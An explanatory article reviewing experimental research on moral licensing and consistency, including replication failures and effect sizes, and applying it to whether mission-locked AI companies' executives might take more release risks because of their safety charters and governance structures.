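# Moral licensing in organizations and in mission-locked AI companies

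## What moral licensing is and why it is raised about mission-locked companies

Moral licensing is a proposed tendency for people to behave worse than they otherwise would after doing something good or showing themselves to be good. Social psychologists have studied it under that name since 2001, mostly in short laboratory and online experiments. They still disagree about how often it happens and whether it happens only under special conditions.

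Moral licensing may also apply to companies, because they too do good works and make moral promises. Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written a public mission into their legal structure to keep the pursuit of profit from overriding safety. If moral licensing occurs in these companies, people who work there might treat the structure as proof of their good intentions and then take risks they would otherwise have refused. No researcher appears to have tested this directly, so the arguments for and against it rely on related evidence about individuals, employees and other kinds of company.

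### Licensing and consistency

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) gives the example of someone who volunteers at the local community center and later finds it more acceptable to "forget" some income on a tax return. The worse behavior can also be a good act left undone. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) counts giving less to charity as well as cheating more. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) defines the effect as past good deeds freeing people to do things they would otherwise avoid "for fear of feeling or appearing immoral".

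Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which a good deed makes further good conduct more likely. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive later signed up to give blood more often than people who hadn't been asked to help. Psychologists had well-developed theories of consistency long before anyone wrote about licensing, which is partly why the licensing findings attracted so much attention.

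Almost any sequence of behavior can be made to fit one or the other of licensing and consistency. A volunteer who later cheats on a tax return seems to show licensing, while one who files honestly seems to show consistency. Neither anecdote is evidence, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without volunteering. Licensing is defined by that comparison, so testing for it requires an experiment.

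### The standard experiment

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group does something good, recalls a good deed or imagines one. A control group does a matching task with no moral content, such as writing a story around neutral words instead of words like "generous" and "fair". Everyone then faces the same second task, which the experimenters sometimes present as part of an unrelated study. It might be a chance to donate part of the payment for taking part, to cheat for a little more money, or to choose between job candidates. Because the groups were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute a reliable difference on the second task to the first one. They call the effect licensing if the good-deed group behaves worse than the control group, and consistency if it behaves better.

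All of this depends on a neutral control group. Some experimenters instead compared people who had recalled a good deed with people who had recalled a bad one. That comparison cannot show licensing, because recalling a bad deed may change behavior too. People sometimes do extra good to make up for a wrong, which psychologists call moral compensation or moral cleansing. Suppose people normally donate $5, recalling a bad deed raises that to $7, and recalling a good deed changes nothing. The good-deed group will give $2 less than the bad-deed group, which looks like licensing even though the good-deed group gave its usual amount.

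In an online study of 940 people, reported in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) compared people who wrote about their own good traits, people who wrote about their own bad traits, and a neutral group. The bad-trait group pledged the most to charity, and the other two groups did not differ. Without the neutral group, the good-trait group's lower pledges would have looked like licensing. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) found that many studies lacked this middle group, and called them "donut" designs. A more recent project to rerun published licensing experiments, which Donnelly (2024) describes in *Moral Licensing*, uses a definition that counts only a shortfall against a neutral baseline.

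### Effect size, publication bias and registered reports

Three statistical terms come up constantly in this literature.

An effect size expresses how far apart two groups are. The usual one is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If a neutral group donates $5 on average, a good-deed group donates $4.40, and the standard deviation is $2, the effect size is 0.60 / 2 = 0.3. Psychologists write it as *d*, or as *g* after a slight correction for small samples. Positive values here mean licensing and negative ones mean consistency. Lakens's textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* reports a median of 0.43 for published effects in psychology. At that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group 61.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.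 At 0.3, the figure is about 58%. The height difference between Dutch men and women has an effect size of about 2, for which the figure is 92.1%.

The size of the measured effect may depend on the choice of control group. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 155 results from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.26 when the comparison group had a negative first task and 0.14 when it had a neutral one. The first figure could be higher because people compensate for the negative task by behaving better afterward, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

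Publication bias is the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. Averaging only the published studies therefore overestimates the effect, because experiments that found nothing are left out. Rotella and colleagues also tracked down unpublished experiments on moral licensing. The average effect was 0.26 in the published results and 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the unpublished ones. Some of the unpublished experiments may have been too poor to merit publication, but a reader who saw only the journals would still get a very different impression of the effect.

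A registered report is one remedy. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data, reviewers assess the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but a 96% success rate is still hard to believe. A licensing effect found in a registered report therefore deserves more weight than the same effect in an ordinary study of similar size.

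### Mission-locked structures

A mission-locked structure is a legal or governance arrangement meant to keep a company to a stated purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have both adopted such arrangements. There are four main types, which companies can combine, and they differ considerably in what they can force a company to do.

The weakest is a charter, meaning here a published statement of purpose and principles. (Lawyers also use the word for the document that creates a corporation, which does bind the company.) Employees, journalists and customers can compare the company's conduct with its charter, but embarrassment is often the only penalty for violating it. A court will not ordinarily enforce a charter unless the company has repeated its terms in a contract or in its founding documents.

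A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a profit-making company, usually through the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The charity's board has a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose. In the United States, a state attorney general can take the board to court for abandoning that purpose, but members of the public generally cannot. The purpose also tends to be broad. If it is to make sure that AI benefits humanity, a board can conclude in good faith that the best way to serve it is to build the most powerful system quickly, before somebody less careful does.

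A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of stockholders and those of other people materially affected by the company's conduct. This protects directors who give up some profit for the mission, but does much less to force them to do so. Only stockholders with at least a minimum stake can sue over the balance, and a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision is safe unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.

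A benefit trust has no financial stake in the company but holds some power over it, such as the power to elect directors, to protect the mission. If the trustees can elect a majority, they can in time replace a board that neglects the mission. But they do not normally run the company, and they cannot order it to delay a product. Their power also depends on documents that someone has the right to amend.

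These arrangements determine who decides and what the deciders are supposed to care about, but not how dangerous a model the company may release. A frontier safety policy addresses that question more directly. It is an AI company's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards its most capable models require. Such a policy might require staff to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until particular protections are in place. But the company writes the policy and can usually change it.

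Moral licensing matters here because the company's structure does not dictate every release decision, so the state of mind of executives and directors can affect the outcome. They exercise judgment under heavy commercial pressure, in cases where well-informed people disagree about whether a given step is reckless, and they know that their company has publicly dedicated itself to safety. Licensing would make them bolder because of this knowledge, while a desire for consistency would make them more cautious, since they would try to live up to their claim to be careful people.

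The behavior of such companies does not settle the question, for the same reason that the anecdote about the tax return does not. We cannot observe how the same company would behave without its structure. Founders who set up a benefit trust probably already differ from other founders in how worried they are about AI and how powerful a system they intend to build.

### From the laboratory to the AI company

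The argument that a protected mission licenses risk has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. If any step fails, the laboratory research no longer supports the conclusion. Mission-locked companies might still take large risks, but because of competition or some other cause.

The argument that licensing occurs in firms first requires the effect to be real in individuals. Rotella and colleagues count hundreds of published papers on licensing and related effects, but they also note that many recent attempts to repeat the experiments have failed, including some with large samples. The average effect in unpublished work is near zero, which also casts doubt on licensing. An argument about firms therefore shouldn't treat licensing in individuals as an established fact.

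The licensing argument also requires that a promise or a structure can license as a deed does, since a company that adopts a charter has not yet done the good that the charter describes. There is some experimental support for this. Merritt and colleagues review experiments in which good intentions seemed to be enough. In one, people who first estimated how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world then gave much lower estimates for the real world than people who were asked only about the real world. Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.53 for deeds that participants merely intended, the largest for any type of first task, but that figure comes from only five results and 553 people, and the plausible range runs from 0.13 to 0.92.

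Even a solid result on intentions might not apply to companies. Participants in an experiment form an intention minutes before the second task, while a company may have adopted its structure years ago. Researchers generally do not expect distant good deeds to have a licensing effect, so Rotella and colleagues excluded experiments on distant memories from their analysis. A company does remind people of its mission through recruiting, speeches and annual statements, which may or may not have the same effect as a recent act. A structure also differs from an intention in that it can take options away from people.

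The effect must then occur in people who are deciding on behalf of an organization. Many directors and managers joined after someone else had set up the structure, so any license they feel would have to be vicarious, coming from the good deeds of a group or employer rather than their own. Rotella and colleagues excluded experiments on vicarious licensing because they reasoned that other people's actions should not alter a participant's self-image or reputation. Their 115 experiments therefore did not test whether an employee's pride in a company's mission has a licensing effect. Corporate decisions also involve several people. A colleague who feels no license might object to a risky plan, but if everyone involved shares the same confidence in the company's virtue, perhaps no one will object.

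Finally, the effect has to be large enough to change decisions about dangerous technology. The second tasks in the experiments mostly involve small donations, minor cheating and hypothetical choices. Rotella and colleagues think that licensing does occur when other people are watching, but they expect only modest lapses from it, and remark that people won't steal a car after donating to charity. A decision to release a powerful model involves billions of dollars, rivals' plans, legal exposure and the leaders' own beliefs about the danger, any of which could outweigh a small licensing effect. A small effect could still matter in a close decision, such as whether to spend another two weeks on testing, but it would be very hard to detect among the handful of mission-locked AI companies.

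## Theories of why a good deed might loosen or tighten later conduct

A safety mission might make a company's leaders bolder or more careful, depending on how good deeds affect later conduct, if they affect it at all. Psychologists have two main explanations of licensing, moral credits and moral credentials, and several explanations of consistency. These explanations lead to different predictions about which wrongs people will allow themselves and for how long.

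### Credits and credentials

The idea of moral credits goes back to the psychologist Mordecai Nisan, who proposed around 1990 that people keep a rough moral balance, which good deeds raise and bad deeds lower. In Ferguson and colleagues' version, people have a level at which they feel comfortably moral, and a good deed that lifts them above it gives them room for a lapse, even though they still think the lapse is wrong. For example, someone who spends Saturday at a food bank might then keep the extra change a cashier hands over by mistake, knowing that the money belongs to the store but still feeling like a decent person overall.

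Moral credentials instead change how people interpret the later act. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) introduced the idea with experiments on hiring. In one scenario, a police chief must fill a post in a force whose white officers are hostile to Black colleagues, and participants say whether the job suits a white person better. Preferring a white officer might reflect racism or a realistic worry about how the other officers would treat a Black recruit. Participants who had just chosen a Black candidate for an unrelated job leaned further toward a white officer than those who had chosen from an all-white list. The first choice had apparently reassured them that they weren't racist, so they could attribute the second to worry about how the recruit would be treated.

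Merritt and colleagues propose two ways to tell the mechanisms apart. People spending credits should judge the later act as harshly as anyone else does but feel freer to commit it, whereas people with credentials should think the act less bad. Credits should also run out, since each lapse uses some up and leaves the person feeling a little worse. Credentials are a kind of evidence, and the same evidence can excuse any number of later acts as long as each can be interpreted innocently. A company charter could therefore excuse a doubtful decision every few months for years if it worked like credentials, but only a few lapses if it worked like credits.

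Credentials can only help with ambiguous acts related to the original deed. Hiring one woman may persuade a manager that a later decision against another woman wasn't sexist, but it has no bearing on whether taking money from the till is theft. Credits can license a wider range of acts because they don't depend on reinterpreting the act, though later theorists limited them too. *Psychological License* (Miller and Effron, 2010) defines a license as feeling able to act without discrediting oneself. A clear wrong in the same area as the good deed isn't licensed, because it makes the person look like a hypocrite.

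Effron and Monin tested these limits on observers, in a study reviewed by Merritt and colleagues. Participants read about a corporate executive who had, for example, promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. In the ambiguous version he cited competence, and in the blatant version he suggested that African Americans make poor managers. Participants condemned him less if they had read about his record of good works, except when the wrong was blatant and the good works were in the same area, such as recruiting minorities. When the act was ambiguous and in the same area as the good works, the record made participants less likely to see discrimination in it, as expected if the record works as credentials. When the wrong was in a different area, such as sexual harassment, they excused it somewhat while agreeing that it was wrong, as expected if the record works as credits. These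 results fit the theory well, but they concern judgments of other people. Ferguson and colleagues found no experiment that had varied both ambiguity and area for participants' own conduct.

### Self-image and reputation

Under either mechanism, the person may be protecting their own opinion of themselves or other people's opinion of them. On the self-image account, people want to keep thinking of themselves as good, so a deed that nobody else knows about can license them to behave worse later. On the reputation account, they want others to think well of them, so the deed helps only if the people who witness the later act have heard of it.

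Monin and Miller's third experiment is evidence for the self-image explanation. Participants with credentials were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion even when the audience didn't know about the credentials. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which participants who imagined an altruistic act rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and these ratings statistically accounted for their greater willingness to choose a luxury over a necessity. But reputation could still matter when the good deed is private, because people may be imagining what others would think if they found out, and Rotella and colleagues later found stronger licensing when someone was watching.

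People also seem to obtain licenses in advance. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* that participants who expected to turn down a Black job applicant first took care to show that they were sensitive to racism. They may have wanted to impress the experimenters or to reassure themselves, so the finding fits either account. It also complicates any study of companies. If executives adopt a mission because they already expect to do something doubtful, the two will occur together even though the mission didn't cause the act.

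### How much a good reputation protects

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much protection a good deed can buy. Suppose an observer thinks an actor equally likely to be a good type or a bad type. Good types do a certain costly good deed with probability 0.8, and bad types do it with probability 0.3. If the actor does the deed, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance that the actor is good at

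0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

The actor then does something doubtful, which good types do with probability 0.4 and bad types with probability 0.7. By the same formula, the observer's belief that the actor is good falls from 0.73 to 0.60. If the observer knew of no good deed, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.36. A flagrant act lowers the belief much more because good types hardly ever commit one. If good types do so with probability 0.02 and bad types with probability 0.4, the belief falls from 0.73 to 0.12 despite the good deed.

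| Observer's belief that the actor is good | No known good deed | After the good deed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any later act | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| After a doubtful act | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| After a flagrant act | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Whether this amounts to a license depends on what the actor needs. Suppose a regulator leaves a company alone as long as it thinks the company is more likely good than bad. The regulator will then tolerate the doubtful act only if the company has already done the good deed, and it won't tolerate the flagrant act either way.

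But suppose the actor values every point of reputation equally. The doubtful act then lowers reputation by 0.14 without the good deed and by 0.12 with it, a small difference. The flagrant act lowers it by 0.45 without the deed and by 0.61 with it, because someone with a good name has more reputation to lose. After a good deed, this actor would be more careful about flagrant wrongs, which is consistency. Concern for reputation can therefore loosen or tighten later conduct.

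The good deed also has to be one that bad types tend to avoid. If they did it with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, the deed would raise the observer's belief only to 0.53, and the doubtful act would then lower it to 0.40. This requirement makes the early experiments hard to explain. In Monin and Miller's hiring task, the Black candidate was the best qualified, and nearly everybody chose that candidate. A well-informed observer would have learned almost nothing from that choice, yet it seemed to give participants a license. Perhaps they didn't realize how common their choice was. People could likewise overrate an AI company's charter if a company that intended to race ahead would find one just as useful.

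Observers can also judge an offender more harshly than the formula predicts. In the formula, a flagrant offender always looks better with a good deed than without one. But people often dislike hypocrites, and Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that claiming to be virtuous can make a later wrong look worse. A fuller model would let observers judge the actor's sincerity as well as goodness.

### Reputation with oneself

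The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole apply similar reasoning to people's opinions of themselves. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) summarize the model in *Identity as Self-Image*. People don't know exactly how generous or honest they are, and their self-image is what they believe about it. Months after a donation, they remember that they gave but not how reluctant they were, so they have to infer their character from the act, much as a stranger would. Someone who remembered the motive perfectly would learn nothing from the act. Because people expect to make these inferences, they choose some acts partly for what they will later conclude about themselves, which economists call self-signaling.

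The numerical example also applies when the observer is the actor some months later. A person who did the good deed and then the doubtful act will look back and believe with probability 0.60 that they are good, which may be comfortable enough. Bénabou and Henkel describe licensing as using up some of the "self-reputational capital" that good conduct has built up. They cite laboratory experiments in China by Hong and colleagues, in which people gave more in front of larger audiences and then gave less in private. Reputation with others can't easily explain the drop in private giving, though people who have just been generous may also feel they have less to spare.

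The same model can also produce consistency. It includes a stock of assets tied to an identity, such as professional skills, friendships within a group or a record of good deeds, and believing in the identity is worth more to people who have more of these assets. Someone who has given ten years to a cause has a lot to lose by concluding that they never cared about it. Suppose the good deed in the example raises the value of each point of self-image by half. The loss from the doubtful act is then equivalent to about 0.18 after the deed, compared with 0.14 without it, and the person becomes more careful. At the extreme, each investment strengthens the identity and makes the next investment more attractive, which economists call escalating commitment. Because the model allows both licensing and consistency, it can't predict which will occur in a particular company. Much would depend on how much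 people there have already invested in the mission and how much they still want to improve their opinion of themselves.

People can also protect their self-image by not finding out how their choices affect others. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 74% took the $5. Other participants didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't took the $6. The experiment was small, but across 22 studies with 6,531 participants, about 40% avoided such information. Exley and Kessler, who added a version in which the participant's own money wasn't at stake, attribute between 19% and 34% of the avoidance to protecting self-image.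 Some of the rest may be inattention or confusion.

Moral credentials can excuse an act only while it can be interpreted as innocent, and people partly create that ambiguity themselves by avoiding information. For example, an AI developer that never tests a model for a dangerous ability can release it with a clearer conscience than one that has seen the test result.

### Why a good deed might bind

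Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, also starts from the observation that people learn about themselves from what they do. Someone who gives to charity concludes that they are the kind of person who gives, and gives again to stay that kind of person. Psychologists often use the theory to explain the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, as in the blood-drive experiment.

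Ferguson and colleagues point out that self-perception theory is close to the theory of moral credentials. In both, a good deed leads people to a favorable conclusion about their character. In self-perception theory they then try to live up to that conclusion, while in credentials theory they feel no further need to prove it. An executive who has decided "I am a careful person" might do either. Self-perception theorists expect people to try harder to live up to the conclusion when the first deed took effort, because an easy deed is weak evidence of character. They expect the effect only when both acts are in the same area.

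| Theory | Doubtful act, same area | Clear wrong, same area | Doubtful act, different area | Clear wrong, different area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral credits | Licensing | No effect | Licensing | Licensing |
| Moral credentials | Licensing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Self-perception | Consistency | Consistency | No effect | No effect |

When Ferguson and colleagues compared these predictions with the published experiments, none of the theories did well. They treated failing to do good, such as giving less to charity, as ambiguous wrongdoing, and doing something bad, such as cheating, as clear wrongdoing. The credentials theory predicts licensing only when the wrongdoing is ambiguous, but they found reliable licensing only when it was clear. They found reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help. They acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity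 is rough, but even so, the table alone is not enough to predict how companies will behave.

### Conditions that favor licensing or consistency

In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin sort the proposed conditions for licensing and consistency into five themes. Two of them, level of abstraction and reflection on values, concern how people think about the good deed. A volunteer can think concretely about the forty meals served last Saturday or abstractly about why hunger matters. Mullen and Monin conclude that thinking concretely about an accomplishment favors licensing, and that connecting the deed with one's values favors consistency.

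Distance in time also tends to make thinking more abstract. In *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann (2022) describe a study in which people sorted objects for a camping trip into fewer, broader groups if the trip was a year away than if it was next weekend. Conway and Peetz (2012) applied this idea to moral memories and found that people who recalled recent good or bad conduct tended to compensate for it, while those who thought about distant moral conduct tended to stay consistent with it. The finding may not be solid, though. Ferguson and colleagues report that when researchers later tried to repeat the result for recent deeds, people who recalled a good deed gave more.

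Third, a good deed's effect may depend on whether the person sees it as progress toward a goal or as a sign of commitment to it. A student who sees an evening's work as progress toward passing an exam may feel free to go out, while one who sees it as a sign of commitment may study more. Labeling people can also encourage them to keep up a behavior. In a 1975 experiment, fifth graders whom adults repeatedly described as tidy littered less than those whom adults told to be tidy.

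Identification, the fourth theme, concerns how much the cause matters to the person. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Democrats had a chance to endorse either Barack Obama or the white candidate John Kerry, then divided money between an organization serving a white community and one serving a Black community. Endorsing Obama led people who scored higher on a measure of prejudice to give more to the white organization, while low scorers gave slightly more to the Black one, though that second result was only marginal. Effron and Conway (2015) similarly suggest that licensing is more likely when people take a good deed as proof that they aren't immoral than when they take it as a sign that morality is central to who they are.

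The last theme is ambiguity. Mullen and Monin agree with the credentials theory that licensing stops when an act would blatantly threaten an identity the person cherishes. They also note that almost no study found both licensing and consistency, which is a reason for caution about all five themes. Suppose people in a neutral group donate $5, those who think concretely about a good deed donate $4.70, and those who think abstractly about one donate $5.30. The last two groups may differ reliably from each other even though neither differs reliably from the neutral group. Such a study would show that framing matters without establishing that a good deed ever licenses or binds anyone.

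### Why a charter is a hard case

A mission charter fits both sets of conditions. It describes unfinished work in abstract terms, such as benefiting humanity, and employees and the public can learn from it what kind of company this is. In these respects it resembles a commitment and should make people more consistent. But adopting a charter is also an achievement. Lawyers and founders may spend many months on it, but then it is finished, and executives can mention it in a recruiting talk alongside the number of safety papers published that year. People who think of it that way have something concrete to their credit. The same executive could see the charter as a commitment when writing to employees and as an achievement when a competitor is about to release a better model.

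How much someone gave up for the charter probably matters too. Founders who gave up money or votes to establish a benefit trust made a difficult sacrifice, which according to self-perception theory should hold them to the mission. An executive who joins five years later benefits from the mission without having made that sacrifice.

A charter is also a promise of future good conduct. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to choose a cookie over a low-fat yogurt if they expected the same choice a week later, apparently because they planned to be virtuous then. A company that intends to adopt stronger safeguards for its next model has a similar excuse for weaker safeguards on the current one, and can reuse that excuse when the next model arrives.

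If licensing does occur, the theories suggest that a company might keep every explicit promise and still take more risk in its judgment calls. Releasing a model that has failed a test in the company's own safety policy would plainly contradict the charter, so the charter should discourage it. Cutting a round of testing short is easier to defend, because careful people sometimes do it for good reasons. Moral credits might also loosen conduct in unrelated areas, such as the handling of customers' data. Bolder decisions aren't necessarily worse, however. Merritt and colleagues note that a license may help people make painful but necessary choices, such as laying off some workers to save a business.

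### From a person to an organization

A company has no self-image, so a license based on self-image must belong to individuals. Leaders are the obvious candidates, since they make the large decisions and often receive personal praise for the company's good works. They might also take more risk because they think a safeguard has reduced the danger. This is risk compensation, which requires no moral license.

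Employees could gain a moral license by belonging to the company. Effron and Conway conclude that seeing members of one's own group do good can be enough to license less virtuous behavior. But some employees turned down better-paid work to join the company for its mission. That was a costly act of their own, and it might make them more determined to see the company keep its word.

Outsiders can also grant something like a license, as when regulators, journalists or customers give a company with a good record the benefit of the doubt. People who might be harmed by a questionable act seem less willing to give the benefit of the doubt. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which a white speaker said "I'm not racist" before making a potentially offensive claim about African Americans. The disclaimer made him seem marginally less racist to white participants but more racist to Black participants.

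Bouzzine and Lueg (2022), in *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, explain how one leader's moral licensing might become routine. The leader gains moral credit from the company's voluntary good works, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR), and at some point treats that credit as permission for misconduct. The misconduct usually needs help, so the leader draws in employees, by pressure if necessary. Colleagues and outsiders who notice it hesitate to intervene because they believe the company and its leader are good, so the leader can repeat it until it becomes an organizational habit. Eventually the harm is too obvious to overlook, and the company's reputation suffers. The company responds with new CSR policies and reports, which restore the leader's credit, and the cycle can start again.

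One of their illustrations is Volkswagen, which publicized its efforts to make its cars greener before the scandal over its cheating on diesel emissions tests. The case fits the sequence, but a single case can't establish the cause. Several of the steps would also happen without licensing. Employees go along with a powerful boss out of fear, and a company in a scandal will advertise its virtues whatever its leaders feel about themselves. Licensing adds a distinct explanation only for the leader's first decision to misbehave and for the mild reaction of the people who notice.

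Overconfidence can spread through a company even if nobody is misbehaving. Bénabou and Henkel describe Bénabou's model of how wishful thinking becomes contagious. Each person's prospects depend on what colleagues do, and colleagues act on what they believe. If they ignore a danger, it grows and becomes more unpleasant to face for anyone who might have spoken up. Denial can spread this way among peers or down a hierarchy, but the same process can also sustain useful morale. An engineer with doubts about a release might prefer to believe that a company with such a mission must have thought of everything.

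Bouzzine and Lueg think management controls can interrupt the cycle they describe. They suggest vetting leaders' past achievements, setting precise rules for spending and reminding leaders about the risk of licensing. But they warn that a leader who visibly overrules such controls entrenches the misconduct further. A frontier safety policy could fail in the same way. If executives override it once and face no consequences, employees will conclude that it can be overridden under pressure.

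## Laboratory experiments and attempts to repeat them

Psychologists developed the theories of moral credits and credentials partly from small experiments, some with only about fifteen people per group. When other researchers repeated the experiments with larger samples, they usually found a much weaker effect, none, or the opposite one. Experiments on how people judge someone else's wrongdoing have produced larger effects, but few researchers have tried to repeat them.

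### Credentials in hiring decisions

For their first experiment, which was about sexism, Monin and Miller gave an anonymous survey to 202 students on a university campus. One group judged whether five sexist statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for example that most women are better off at home with the children. A second group judged the same statements about "some women", which are easier to agree with. A third group read no statements. All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen, and rated whether a man or a woman would suit the job better. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored a man.

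Participants in the "most women" group had the best opportunity to show they weren't sexist, and the men among them then favored a man most strongly. These men averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had read about "some women" (an effect size of 0.87) and 4.6 for men who had read no statements (0.61). Women in the three groups gave nearly identical answers. Monin and Miller hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes, and unexpected results in a subgroup often turn out to be flukes.

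Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 3,134 people in *Many Labs 3*, a project on whether the results of psychology experiments change over a university semester. Most were students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada, and the rest took part online. The "most women" group averaged 4.44 and the "some women" group 4.31, an effect size of about 0.14. Men and women reacted alike. With so many participants, this small gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but only about one in seven of the separate samples showed a reliable effect by itself. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked directly whether women are as able as men to do any kind of job. That fits the credentials theory, in which people feel freer to express an ambiguous preference without changing their principles.

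Ebersole and colleagues ran one of the most successful retests of a licensing experiment, but they left out the group that read no statements, so the result doesn't quite establish licensing. Without that neutral group, there is no way to tell whether rejecting blatant sexism made people bolder or agreeing with a milder sexist statement made the other group more careful.

The result about the police chief came from Monin and Miller's second experiment. Its 132 participants, all Princeton undergraduates, first picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The star applicant, who had the best grades and a degree from the most prestigious college, was a Black man for some participants, a white woman for others and a white man for the rest. The other four applicants were always white men. Participants then rated either the police job or the cement company's sales job. Those who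 had seen a female star applicant also leaned further toward a man for the sales job than the control group did.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment online with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report. Chambers (2023), in *Revisiting moral licensing*, endorsed their plan based on four reviews before they collected the data. The team also added groups whose credentials didn't match the later question, such as people who saw a Black star applicant and then rated the sales job. The table gives each group's average on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference and positive numbers favor a white officer or a man. It leaves out the few participants who preferred a Black officer or a woman.

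| Star applicant in the first task | Police job | Sales job |
|---|---|---|
| White man (control) | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Black man | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| White woman | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Seeing a Black star applicant made almost no difference to ratings of the police job. The effect size was 0.04, with a plausible range from −0.19 to 0.27, which includes both zero and the 0.14 that Ebersole and colleagues found. For the sales job, people who had seen a female star applicant leaned less toward a man than the control group did. The effect size was −0.39, with a range from −0.62 to −0.16, which excludes a licensing effect. This consistency effect appeared only when both tasks concerned women, as self-perception theory would predict, but the theory would also predict consistency for the police job, where there was none.

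One reviewer raised the problem mentioned earlier, that choosing the best applicant is weak evidence of a person's attitudes. In the original experiment, 83% of participants chose the star applicant. In the retest, 75% of participants chose the same résumé when it belonged to a white man, 83% when it belonged to a Black man and 86% when it belonged to a white woman. Many participants may have been trying to treat women and minorities well from the start, and those who then rated the sales job may have continued to do so.

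Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each participant cared about reputation in general. People who care a great deal might hide a questionable preference until they have a credential and then express it. The researchers found no sign of this, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

In another well-known experiment, people who endorsed Barack Obama later favored a white job applicant. Xiao and colleagues summarize a variation by Giurge and colleagues, in which Democrats who could endorse a woman over male politicians were no more likely afterward to favor men for a stereotypically masculine job. This suggests that the Obama result doesn't extend easily to other endorsements, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong, because the variation tested sex rather than race.

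### Virtuous words, green products and recalled deeds

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people could license themselves just by writing about their own virtues. Some participants copied out nine positive words, such as "caring" and "compassionate", and used them in a short story about themselves. Others did the same with negative or neutral words. In one experiment, participants then said how much they would give to charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory in an industry whose members had agreed to run costly toxic-gas filters 60% of the time, and said how often they would run theirs. The factory task resembles an executive's decision about how fully to honor a voluntary safety commitment.

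People who wrote about their good traits gave less than the neutral group in one experiment and ran the filters less in the other, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.59. But each experiment had only 46 participants, divided among three groups. The plausible range was −0.11 to 1.35 for the first effect and −0.12 to 1.30 for the second, so either effect could have been zero.

Small experiments like these have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With 15 people in each of two groups and a true effect of 0.6 standard deviations, the power is about 35%. Low power also distorts the published record, because estimates from small samples vary widely and those that are large by chance are the most likely to be statistically significant and get published.

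In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and colleagues repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students and the filter experiment with 150, both in a laboratory. They found no reliable difference between the groups in either. These two retests could probably have detected effects as large as the original ones, but would have missed a true effect of 0.26 at least three times out of four. The third attempt, the online study of 940 people, was large enough to be informative about small effects. It included both tasks, and writing about one's good traits didn't change the answers to either. On average, participants said they would run the filters slightly more than the agreed 60% of the time. When Blanken and colleagues combined the two original experiments with their three retests, the average effect size was 0.07, with a range from −0.20 to 0.35.

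Roughly half of the participants in the retests did not follow the instructions. Some wrote about another person, and others wrote that they were not especially caring. Including these people might have hidden a real effect, since they had hardly affirmed their own virtue, but the researchers still found no licensing when they looked only at people who had written about their own good traits. The writing task is also a poor way to study the question, because so many participants get it wrong.

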